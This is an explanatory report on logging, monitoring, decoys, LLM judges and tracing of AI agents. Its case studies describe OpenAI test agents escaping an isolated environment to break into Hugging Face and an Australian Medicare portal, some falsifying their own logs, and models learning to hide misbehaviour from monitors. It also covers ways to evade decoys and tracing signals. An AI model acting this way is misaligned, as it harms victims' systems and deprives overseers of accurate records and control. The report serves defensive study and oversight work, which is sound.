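In one of the guidance's scenarios, several agents cooperate to approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. Planning, retrieval and execution take place in different agents, and the fragmented logs make it hard to find which decision caused the error. The guidance recommends a unified log of exchanges between agents, human-readable tool results, and several independent monitoring systems whose records staff can compare. It also advises companies to deny agents write access to logs and require human approval for any request to delete them. These controls would have stopped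 the update agent in another scenario, which deletes firewall logs at an insider's request.

In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose arranging the records as a graph that links prompts, plans, tool calls, intermediate reasoning and outcomes. An investigator could start from one read of bank details and follow the links back to the invoice that preceded it, instead of scrolling through the whole night's records. They report no tests of whether this makes investigations faster or more accurate. A link may also show only that one event came before another, not that the first caused the second.

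### Can investigators rely on recorded reasoning?

Many models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text may appear to explain why the invoice matcher read the bank details. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two properties that affect its value. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the factors that drove the model's behaviour. It is monitorable if a person or program reading it can detect errors or misconduct. The paper argues that evidence for one property does not establish the other. For example, a monitor may correctly flag a run because the text mentions collecting account numbers, even though the stated motive is false.

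Evidence from 2026 supports using recorded reasoning with caution. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a finding by Guan and colleagues that most current frontier models are fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. It also cites work by Haskins and colleagues, in which models trained on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of what they wrote. In the paper's own experiments, which used grade-school mathematics and gave the models no reason to hide anything, correct answers still often came with invalid reasoning, more so on harder problems. An earlier study cited in the paper offers some support for monitoring, because models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that they could not do without writing out their steps.

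Detecting misconduct requires only monitorability, but an investigator who wants to know why an agent acted needs faithful reasoning. The recorded reasoning may not be faithful, so it is most useful as a lead. If it mentions an instruction in invoice 27, the investigator can check that invoice. If it mentions a request from Maria that is missing from the chat interface's log, the log is better evidence, provided it is complete. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious does not rule out hijacking or overstepping.

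Some providers also show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning or withhold it altogether. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* recommends that any claim based on reasoning specify which text the investigator examined and how much access they had. An incident report should do the same, because a summary can omit important parts of the reasoning.

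### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. In the text adopted in 2024, both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

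None of these duties applied in November 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for the systems listed in Annex III, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain all three articles. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices, Zhao gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

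The invoice matcher probably does not count as high-risk, because it only compares business documents, although an agent that screened job applicants probably would. Other rules may matter sooner for finance. Kuehlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's second payment services directive as examples of rules that require transactions to be attributable, authorised and auditable.

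A company could comply with Article 12 and still be unable to explain the bulk read. Zhao objects that the article requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Technical standards may add detail, but in late September 2026 the international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

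### Privacy and storage

A thief can gain more by stealing an agent's log if it contains more detail. Storage may be a smaller problem. If a company's agents make 500,000 tool calls a day and each takes 20 kilobytes to record, six months of logs take up about 1.8 terabytes. Logging the full context of each call could multiply that by ten, but much of the increase would be duplicated text.

Companies can keep most of the evidence without copying all the data. For the bulk read, the log needs the suppliers' identifiers and a record that the agent received their bank details, but not the account numbers. The content of incoming invoices is harder to omit, since a hidden instruction could be anywhere in the text. The company could encrypt that content and require two people to approve access.

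Companies can also delete content while keeping the hash chain intact. The system in *aiAuthZ* stores sensitive content in encrypted fields and clears them when the retention period ends. It keeps the rows and logs each erasure as an event. Investigators can still verify the chain because each row's hash depends on a fingerprint of the content, not the encrypted copy. They can prove that the agent made a particular call and that the system allowed it, but they can no longer read the deleted content, such as an invoice the agent opened.

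Even a fingerprint (hash) can reveal a short piece of data. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a thief with an ordinary computer could hash them all and look for a match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this unless the thief has the key.

Retention periods can differ by type of record. Identifiers, grants, outcomes and hashes take little space and reveal less than full content, so a company could keep them for a year or more. It might delete full content sooner, but not before it is likely to discover an attack. Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft 11 days after the intruder first entered its Salesforce records, so a company that deleted content after a week would have lost the evidence of the intruder's first day.

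## What can be detected when no baseline exists?

A learned baseline takes time to build. Solomon and colleagues, for example, first had to train their detectors on logs of a system's normal behaviour. Companies also have to watch agents for which they have no such logs, and sometimes no registry entry. This happens in four situations:

- *A new agent.* The company with the invoice-matching agent deploys another one to process credit notes. Its registry entry names an owner and a purpose, but it has never run.
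- *An unregistered agent.* An employee connects an agent to the accounting system without telling anyone. It may have run for months, but nobody has recorded what it is for.
- *A single-job agent.* The invoice matcher creates a sub-agent to recheck ten invoices, and the sub-agent shuts down half a minute later.
- *An outside agent.* A supplier's agent logs in to the company's supplier portal to upload invoices. The company receives its requests but has no access to its instructions.

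It is realistic for an agent to run for only half a minute. A security chief quoted by Help Net Security described the difficulty of auditing AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic and still be unable to tell which agent produced it. According to the same article, just over half of the organisations surveyed typically needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly, and an agent created for a single job will have stopped running long before then.

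### Unlisted identities

The simplest method is to raise an alarm whenever an unlisted agent appears. Software collects every agent identity and key that the company's systems have received, removes those in the registry and reports the rest. Here, the reconciliation that ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend serves as a detector. It needs no model of normal behaviour, so an unlisted agent triggers an alarm with its first request, even if it only opens a harmless file.

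The software can miss short-lived agents if it makes the comparison too rarely. If it lists the running agents once an hour, an agent that runs for 30 seconds has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing. Checking each agent's identity when it connects avoids this problem. Staff can't register every sub-agent by hand, but the parent agent's signed delegation record could serve as a temporary entry. A sub-agent without such a record would then count as unlisted.

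Reconciliation misses any agent that uses a listed identity. If the employee's agent works through the employee's own account, the accounting system records only the employee. The method also does little to detect outside agents, which do not belong in the company's registry. The company can list its suppliers' accounts, but a supplier may give an agent its login without telling the company.

### History borrowed from similar agents

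A new agent can start with its peer group's baseline. A second invoice matcher deployed for the company's subsidiary should make roughly as many supplier lookups per invoice as the first. Calls per day would be a poor comparison, because the subsidiary may receive far fewer invoices. Sharif's draft also allows a signed message to carry an agent's own baseline to a new host, so the agent keeps its history when it moves.

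The detector needs proof that an agent belongs to the group. The company's backup agents might routinely copy whole tables, so if a hijacked agent could declare itself a backup agent, its theft of the supplier file would look normal. Sharif therefore requires a recognised authority to sign a statement of the group's purpose, its members and the dates for which the statement is valid. An attacker might also create many agents to make abnormal behaviour look common, or to keep each agent's share of a theft small. The draft counters this with a rule that flags the rapid creation of identities by one keyholder, but the rule would also flag an agent that legitimately creates many sub-agents.

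A comparison can be poor even when the signature is valid. The credit-note agent resembles the invoice matcher in some ways, but the company built it for a task the invoice matcher doesn't do. An unregistered agent has no attested group. An analyst could compare it with the agents that behave most like it, but a thief's agent that imitates the invoice matcher would then pass as one.

While a new agent builds up its own history, the company can limit the harm it could do. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in stages. The credit-note agent might start with one supplier, with a clerk approving each result. When these limits change, the company will need to replace any profile learned under them.

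### Fixed rules

Written rules work from an agent's first action. They can describe known attacks or forbid certain actions. A rule that no agent may delete firewall logs would flag the update agent described in the joint guidance the first time it tried to delete them.

The guidance points to two public catalogues for ideas about what to look for. The GenAI Security Project of OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a list of risks for agents, and MITRE ATLAS collects the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Both describe attacks in general terms, so a company still has to translate a risk such as tool misuse into conditions on its own tools and data.

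Some rules that look fixed need a baseline. Sharif's required categories include an invalid signature and the use of one key in two places at once, which software can check without any history. They also include a spike in an agent's activity, which is hard to interpret without knowing the usual level. The owner of a new agent would have to guess a limit and correct it later.

Rules are most efficient when they target a step that many attacks depend on, because one rule then covers all of those attacks. Jon Baker of AttackIQ told IT Brew that attackers can often reach their later goals only after an earlier step, such as gaining more privileges or moving from one system to another. But someone who hijacks the invoice matcher can skip that step, because the agent already has access to suppliers' bank details. Fixed rules also miss harm done through ordinary actions if the rules' writer did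 not foresee it.

### Decoys

A decoy is a credential, file, record or server that has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. The company could add 24 invented suppliers to its file of 2,400. No real invoice mentions them, so the invoice matcher does not need to look them up. A thief who copied the whole file would read a decoy. The chance of reading one would be about 64 per cent for a thief who copied 100 records at random, and about 9 per cent for one who copied ten. A thief who read only the suppliers named on incoming invoices would never touch a decoy.

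Decoys can raise false alarms too. A backup program copies every record, including the decoys, as would the one-off check of all suppliers' account numbers. To ignore these alarms, the company has to know about the work that causes them, which again requires someone to declare it.

A decoy server can also gather evidence about what is attacking it. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, had 15 models attack fake services, with six runs for each combination of model and main harness. One service appeared to hold keys for deploying software. It worked as follows:

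1. To open a session, the agent had to name its model, as if the connection required this.
2. To obtain the keys, it had to write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
3. Software accepted the first plausible model name, after discarding placeholders and names that agents commonly borrow from older models.
4. If no plausible name remained, the software compared short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with samples from known models.

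On two of the services, this method identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs, even when the attacker's task or harness was not in the training samples. Guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. Most of the accuracy came from the declared names. The writing alone identified the model in only 45 per cent of runs on one service and 54 per cent on the other.

An attacker can tell the agent to lie about which model it is. In a smaller test with six models, that instruction cut the accuracy of declared names from 95 to 8 per cent. A classifier still identified the model from its writing in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent without the instruction. These figures are higher than in the main test, but the smaller test used only one task and the classifier already had samples from every model.

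Another decoy identified the harness in 92 per cent of runs across four harnesses. It relied on harness behaviour that the model does not control. For example, some harnesses hide part of a password before the model reads it, so the agent submits an incomplete password. The decoy also left a request unanswered for 150 seconds and recorded when the harness stopped waiting.

Pasquini and colleagues tested only AI agents instructed to attack. Their results show how well a decoy distinguishes one model or harness from another, but they don't measure how well it distinguishes an agent from a person or how often legitimate users would encounter it by accident. A small public deployment has since recorded real attacks, including one by a model and harness that were not in the experiments.

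Attackers can learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI tool for finding security weaknesses correctly identified open-source decoy servers in 97 per cent of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19 per cent when it did not. Examples of such clues in *SoK* (2025), a survey of decoys and language models, include a system monitor whose output never changes and a text editor that does not work. An invented supplier in a real database is probably harder to recognise, because everything around it is genuine.

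How a decoy asks for information also matters. Pasquini and colleagues also tried hiding an instruction in the service's text that told the agent to report its model. Agents gave their true model name in none of 30 runs, compared with 14 of 15 when the service required the name to connect. Every agent that received the hidden instruction recognised it as a prompt injection, and many then told their operator that the server was a trap.

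### A model that judges one run

A language model can read the record of a single run and decide whether the agent behaved safely, without seeing earlier runs. In *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, Wang and Gao (2026) tested this on 5,219 recorded runs from four benchmarks. They compared JEV, a model that answers fixed questions without explaining its answers, with four general language models. Each model received the user's request, the available context and the agent's actions with their results, and scored the risk from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more counted as an alarm.

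The table compares JEV with GLM-5.2, the general model with the best overall result. MCPHunt, the largest benchmark, tests whether agents carry sensitive data from one service to another.

| Measure | JEV | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs detected, average of four benchmarks | 79.2% | 64.1% |
| Precision, average of four benchmarks | 77.1% | 91.9% |
| Unsafe runs detected, MCPHunt | 69.1% | 31.2% |
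| Precision, MCPHunt | 54.7% | 79.8% |
| Median time per verdict | 0.99 seconds | 33.29 seconds |
| Estimated cost of 1,000 verdicts | $0.20 | $14.89 |

About 22 per cent of the MCPHunt runs were unsafe, far more than a company should expect. The published figures imply that JEV flagged about 17 per cent of the safe runs and GLM-5.2 about 2 per cent. If only 1 per cent of runs were unsafe, JEV's precision would be about 4 per cent and GLM-5.2's about 13 per cent. Wang and Gao suggest using JEV to select runs for closer review, which would make sense if a more precise check followed.

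Both judges did worse on runs of more than 16 steps than on runs of five to eight. Length may not be the cause, because MCPHunt has the longest runs and is also the hardest benchmark for these two judges. Another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, returned a valid verdict for only 58.8 per cent of runs, so a company that used it would have to decide what to do with the rest.

Other tests were much less favourable. In *Trust No Tool* (2026), which covers agents that receive misleading information from their tools, GPT-5.4 flagged about 76 per cent of malicious runs but also more than 80 per cent of harmless ones, so its alarms did not help a defender tell them apart. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a smaller model tried to identify failed runs rather than misuse. It gave 640 of 660 runs the maximum score for failure, and its AUROC was 0.483, slightly worse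 than guessing. This result comes from one model with one prompt, but it is a reason to test a judge on known cases before relying on it.

A judge that doesn't rely on an agent's history must still know the agent's task. It can recognise a bulk read of bank details as suspicious if it knows the agent was asked to match invoices, but from the reads alone it can't tell theft from a one-off check of account numbers. The company can supply the request given to a new agent, and the one given to a sub-agent if the parent agent's log includes it. An unregistered agent's prompts may be on an employee's laptop, and an outside agent's operator holds that agent's prompts.

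Detection must be fast to stop a single-job agent before it finishes. GLM-5.2 would typically return its result too late to stop an agent that runs for 30 seconds. JEV might be fast enough, but Wang and Gao tested it only on completed runs.

### Telling agents from people and scripts

An unregistered agent using an employee's account would be easier to find if software could detect that the requests did not come from a person. The supplier portal has a similar problem, because its visitors may include a supplier's staff, a simple script that uploads files every night and an AI agent that decides what to do next.

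Response time helps to distinguish machines from people. In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), test agents running on GPT-4o typically replied to a decoy server within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. But most of the ordinary bots that attacked the server also replied within 1.7 seconds, so response time did not distinguish agents from ordinary bots.

Session length is ambiguous too. *A Practical Honeypot-Based Threat Intelligence Framework for Cyber Defence in the Cloud* (2025) recorded 12,224 attempts to connect to a decoy through SSH, a system for remote login. Sessions averaged 4.23 seconds, after the researchers excluded those above 9.5 seconds. They take short sessions as a sign of scripts and suggest that some long ones may involve people. But an agent that explores a system step by step could also produce a long session.

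Attackers can also change their timing. All three experts interviewed about timing for *Signals in the Noise* doubted its value as a main indicator. One expected a rogue AI to work during office hours and pause overnight. An agent with no deadline might unintentionally resemble a person by spreading a large task over many ordinary steps.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) measured how much such disguises help. They recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses of 14 models as they searched Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. A classifier recognised the most distinctive model with an F1 score of 96 per cent (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found). Timing was the strongest evidence, and random delays sharply reduced accuracy. After retraining on delayed sessions, the classifier regained most of its accuracy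 by relying more on where and how the agents clicked.

This is less useful for recognising an unknown visitor than it sounds. Lugoloobi and colleagues assumed the visitor was already known to be an agent, and included no people or ordinary scripts. Accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the harness without retraining the classifier. It also needed a long visit. Its average F1 score was 27 per cent after ten recorded events and 72 per cent after 100. A supplier's agent that uploads one invoice might not produce enough events.

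Technical details of the connection can provide evidence from the first visit. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents, several conventional scripts and their own staff to test websites, and analysed 1,383 visits. They compared three kinds of evidence:

- *Network address.* This was weak on its own. Agents on a user's computer share the user's address, and two cloud services sent their agents through home internet connections.
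- *Encryption settings.* When a program opens a secure connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports. The lists from simple download scripts differed from those of browsers. But agents that controlled Chrome often produced the same list as a person using Chrome.
- *Browser details.* These include the reported software version, fonts, screen size and the headers sent with each request. Automation software can leave inconsistencies among them.

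Fayolle and colleagues report that they could distinguish all six agents from people and from one another by combining the evidence. Stealth features often made agents easier to detect. A reputation database flagged the addresses used by one service's stealth mode as abusive in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for its ordinary cloud mode. However, the human visits came from only two laptops. Visitors to a public website use a much wider range of devices and settings, so the results do not establish how many of them the site would mistake for agents.

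Challenges designed to stop bots are not a reliable alternative. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and one version of Claude for Chrome got past every defence in the study, including CAPTCHAs and two combinations of several defences. Scripts are easier to stop with an unfamiliar question, because they can answer only what their programmers prepared for. Pasquini and colleagues require an original risk assessment, which would probably stop most scripts, but people could write one too.

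*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also points out that an agent's behaviour on a website depends on its user's prompt as well as its software. Samples from agents that shop may therefore be a poor guide to agents that upload invoices. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the visitor was an agent, and many suppliers use agents legitimately.

### Misuse that needs an owner or a purpose

Suppose an agent copies 200 purchase orders in an afternoon. It has permission to read them, touches no decoy and breaks no written rule. If it is the new credit-note agent, its owner can say whether the work requires those orders. If it is unregistered, someone first has to find the person who started it. If it is a sub-agent, it may be following its instructions exactly, so whether the copying is misuse depends on the request its parent received. If the requests came through a supplier's login, only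 the supplier can confirm that it authorised them.

The table shows what each method can contribute in these situations, and what remains undetectable without an owner or a purpose.

| Method | New agent | Unregistered agent | Single-job agent | Outside agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry reconciliation | No alarm, because the agent is listed | Alarm, unless it uses a listed identity or an employee's account | Alarm if it has no recorded parent | Little use |
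| Peer-group comparison | Works if similar agents exist and membership is attested | No attested group | Can use earlier jobs with the same configuration | Limited to comparing accounts that use the portal |
| Fixed rules | Detect forbidden actions from the start | Detect them in systems that the company monitors | Must block at once to prevent harm | Cover only requests to the company |
| Decoys | Detect searching beyond the task | Detect searching, whatever identity it uses | Detect searching, if the short job reaches a decoy | Detect probing of the company's systems |
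| Model judging one run | Can compare actions with the recorded task | Often has only the actions | Needs the parent's request and a fast verdict | Has only the requests |
| **Undetectable until someone supplies an owner or purpose** | Permitted but unneeded actions, if the recorded purpose is vague | Permitted copying that the job does not need | A harmful job that the parent passes on as ordinary work | Ordinary requests that the account holder did not authorise |

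## How is an agent traced when its owner is unknown?

A company can block an outside agent that it catches misusing its systems, but it needs to reach whoever runs the agent to find out what it was doing or to stop it from returning under another name. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem agent attribution and argues that it is hard because the evidence is split between the affected company and the vendor that hosts the agent's AI model. The company has a record of what the agent did but not of the account behind it. The vendor has logs linked to an account but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm. The paper's main example is the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026.

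### Two investigations of one attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents in the test were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but some reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alarm about network scanning leads staff to the test, which they allow to continue |
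| 5 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | | Tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into production systems | |
| 16 July | The company discloses the attack, without knowing whose agents were involved | |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alarm about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems leads staff back to the test |
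| 20 July | The company confirms that its evidence matches OpenAI's | Staff link the attack to OpenAI's agents |

Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack on its own. Throughout, OpenAI had the logs of the agents responsible, but its alarms were about damage to its own systems, and on 19 July its staff still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

Three pieces of matching evidence linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords or keys among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. When they told Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned that it was responsible only because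 it had asked for the credentials to be revoked. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

Chocron and colleagues say that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. That is fair, although the server name did point to OpenAI. Such a clue helps only if an investigator recognises it and the other company can quickly find the run it came from.

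### What OpenAI's logs established

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, its logs could answer questions that Hugging Face's could not. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining them. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering the actions and reasoning of one agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives these findings:

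- *Scale.* OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.
- *Models.* About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.
- *Coordination.* One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents then divided further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came down from it.
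- *Motive.* The agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI's report gives a different motive, describing the models as trying to find or steal solutions to the test. Both groups of investigators had access to the same company's logs and broadly agree about what the agents did, so the agents' motive seems harder to establish than their actions.

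METR's figures are also estimates. The transcripts cover just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. In about 7 per cent of them, an agent had falsified part of its own record to show a different command from the one it ran. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but they could not rule out that some agents had edited or deleted logs afterwards.

The investigators could not read so much text, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. These problems are a reason to treat the account of how the agents cooperated in the attack with more caution, but they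 do not cast doubt on OpenAI's responsibility, which rests on matches between two companies' records.

### The Medicare portal

In the Hugging Face case, the victim knew about the attack before OpenAI did, but in the Australian case OpenAI knew first. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines requested data from an Australian government website and was refused. It then broke into a separate portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

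OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security team noticed the message the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in parliament on 23 November. The article adds that the prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

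For the first 54 days of the delay, neither OpenAI nor the government knew. OpenAI then knew for 30 days before the government did, and the agency took another five days to confirm what it had been told.

During the first period, OpenAI found the break-in by searching its own records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company discovered it while reviewing its models' training after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the discovery might have taken even longer. Services Australia also had logs, but the tabled emails show its staff checking them in September to see whether the agent had done no more than OpenAI said. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according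 to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

OpenAI knew who owned the agent and who its victim was, so the next 30 days did not involve tracing. Kwon said that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, but now thinks it is better to inform them early with partial information.

Searching old records on this scale is expensive. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. According to Information Age, it had also informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Monitoring agents as they work is faster. Kwon said that an alarm now goes off when a model in testing uses the internet in an unplanned way, and that this allowed OpenAI to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours.

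In early advice sent to the prime minister on 12 October, the parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations that resulted from a separate government review, but it did not publish the review's findings. The recommendation on mandatory incident reporting is only that the government "consider" it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), though some news reports describe it as settled.

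Independent experts might shorten the first part of a delay like this one, and a reporting duty would shorten the second. But both measures start from the AI company's records, so neither helps a victim that notices an attack before the company does, as Hugging Face did, to find out which company to call.

### Tracing an agent with a planted signal

Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol that starts with the victim. An authorised party, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. The agent passes what it reads to its AI model, so the signal appears in the model vendor's logs, next to the customer's account.

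Suppose that an unknown agent emails the accounts department of the company with the invoice-matching agent. It poses as a supplier and asks a clerk to change the supplier's bank details. The company reports this to the police, who trace the agent in four steps:

1. *Plant the signal.* The police help the clerk to write a reply that contains an invented case number, such as AP-7Q4K92.
2. *Ask the vendors.* They note when the agent read the reply, say 14:03, and ask each participating vendor to search its logs from 14:01 to 14:05 for that number. The margin allows for queues and for clocks that disagree.
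3. *Search.* Each vendor checks the sessions that were active in those four minutes. The cost depends on how many there were, not on the size of the whole log.
4. *Return the result.* A vendor that finds matches ranks them. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the result to the police, who may need a court order to obtain the customer's name.

The police don't need to know beforehand which vendor hosts the model, though a good guess would save time. The decoy servers that Pasquini and colleagues tested could often identify an attacker's model, but not the account. Knowing the model would suggest which vendor to ask first.

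Planting a signal is easy when the agent accepts messages. If the agent only visits places of its own choosing, the authorised party has to predict where it will go next, which may be possible if, for instance, it is working through a company's servers in order. The party then puts the signal there, in a file or page that records when it is opened. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

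A website could also prepare in advance. In the protocol, any text can serve as the signal if it is long enough and unique within the time window, so a portal could put a new reference number in every response and store it with the time it was sent. If a visitor later looked suspicious, investigators could ask vendors to search for the number that visitor had received. Services Australia could have traced the agent in June this way, but only if it had noticed the break-in and OpenAI had searched the logs of its own test runs as well as its customers' sessions.

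### Exact text or meaning

A case number is an exact-text signal, meaning that the vendor finds it by searching for the same characters. It works well when the agent's owner is not trying to hide, as with a hijacked or badly configured agent. In the tests, the search recovered every code that Chocron and colleagues had planted in conversations and web server responses.

However, a code has to reach the model intact. Many agents shorten a web page before the model reads it, and a voice agent may mishear a number. A code's position on the page affects whether it gets through. In one test, a second model removed anything that looked like tracking data from each server response. Codes in file names still reached the agent's model 90 per cent of the time and codes in the visible text 87 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for codes in the page's hidden descriptive tags.

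An owner who wants to avoid tracing can reword all incoming text, which destroys exact codes. A meaning-based signal is meant to survive this. It consists of properties such as the writer's mood, the way they frame a problem or the layout of a page. For example, the clerk's reply might sound impatient, compare the situation with a family matter and ask every question twice. A rewording that keeps the meaning tends to keep such properties, and a classifier at the vendor can look for them in each session.

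### The m-of-k rule

A single property, such as writing impatient messages, is shared by too many people to identify anyone, so the protocol uses a combination. The authorised party starts with a list of n properties, secretly picks k of them at random and plants those. The vendor counts how many of the k its classifier finds in each session, and reports a match if it finds at least m.

Suppose that k is 5, that each property turns up by chance in 20 per cent of ordinary sessions, and that the classifier finds each planted property 90 per cent of the time. If the properties occur independently, the chance that an ordinary session contains at least four of the five is

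5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0064 + 0.00032 ≈ 0.67%

Raising m reduces the number of wrong matches but makes it more likely that the search misses the right session:

| Properties required | Chance of finding the right session | Wrong matches among 10,000 ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 579 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 67 |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 3 |

In practice, properties occur together. For example, an impatient writer is also more likely to repeat a question. Chocron and colleagues therefore measured the rate of wrong matches instead of calculating it.

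The random choice also makes evasion harder, because even an attacker who knows the whole list of properties does not know which five to remove. The tests with conversations used a list of 30, which gives 142,506 possible sets of five.

### Results for three kinds of agent

Chocron and colleagues tested meaning-based signals on three kinds of agent. The communication agents held synthetic 12-message conversations. The web agents collected pages from the public internet. The cyber agent attempted 15 hacking exercises on servers the researchers built for the test. The table gives the share of marked sessions that the search found when the owner did nothing, when the owner had all incoming text reworded, and when the owner knew the list of properties and replaced any that appeared. The last column gives the share of unmarked sessions that the search matched by mistake.

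| Agent | Rule | No evasion | Rewording | Targeted replacement | Wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Misuse is as rare here as it is among tool calls, so even a low rate of wrong matches returns many innocent sessions. If a vendor had 10,000 conversations in the time window and one belonged to the fraudster, the 3-of-5 rule would return about 150 innocent sessions with it. Requiring six of nine properties cut wrong matches to 0.20 per cent, or about 20 sessions, but found only 79.0 per cent of the marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues describe vendors with millions of simultaneous sessions, and for one million the stricter rule would still return about 2,000 innocent ones. A single meaning-based search can therefore produce a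 shortlist but cannot identify an account.

Repeating the test, which Chocron and colleagues did not try, would narrow the list. If the clerk exchanged a second message with the agent, using five newly chosen properties, only sessions that matched both times would remain. At a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent, two independent tests would leave about 225 wrong matches in a million sessions, and three would leave about three. The tests would not be fully independent, however, because a session that resembles one set of properties may well resemble another.

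The results are provisional for three other reasons. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, so the classifier had more text in which to find the properties. The error rate for cyber agents comes from only 150 unmarked sessions. No vendor took part, so the researchers ran the searches on data they had assembled rather than on real customers' logs.

### What evasion costs

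Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion damages the agent's own work, because a filter that removes the properties also removes information the agent needs. With nine properties in each conversation, targeted replacement doubled the length of messages and lost 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers. A fraudster who loses a quarter of the account numbers will struggle to complete the fraud. In tests with six properties on the hacking exercises, the same kind of filter reduced the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 per cent.

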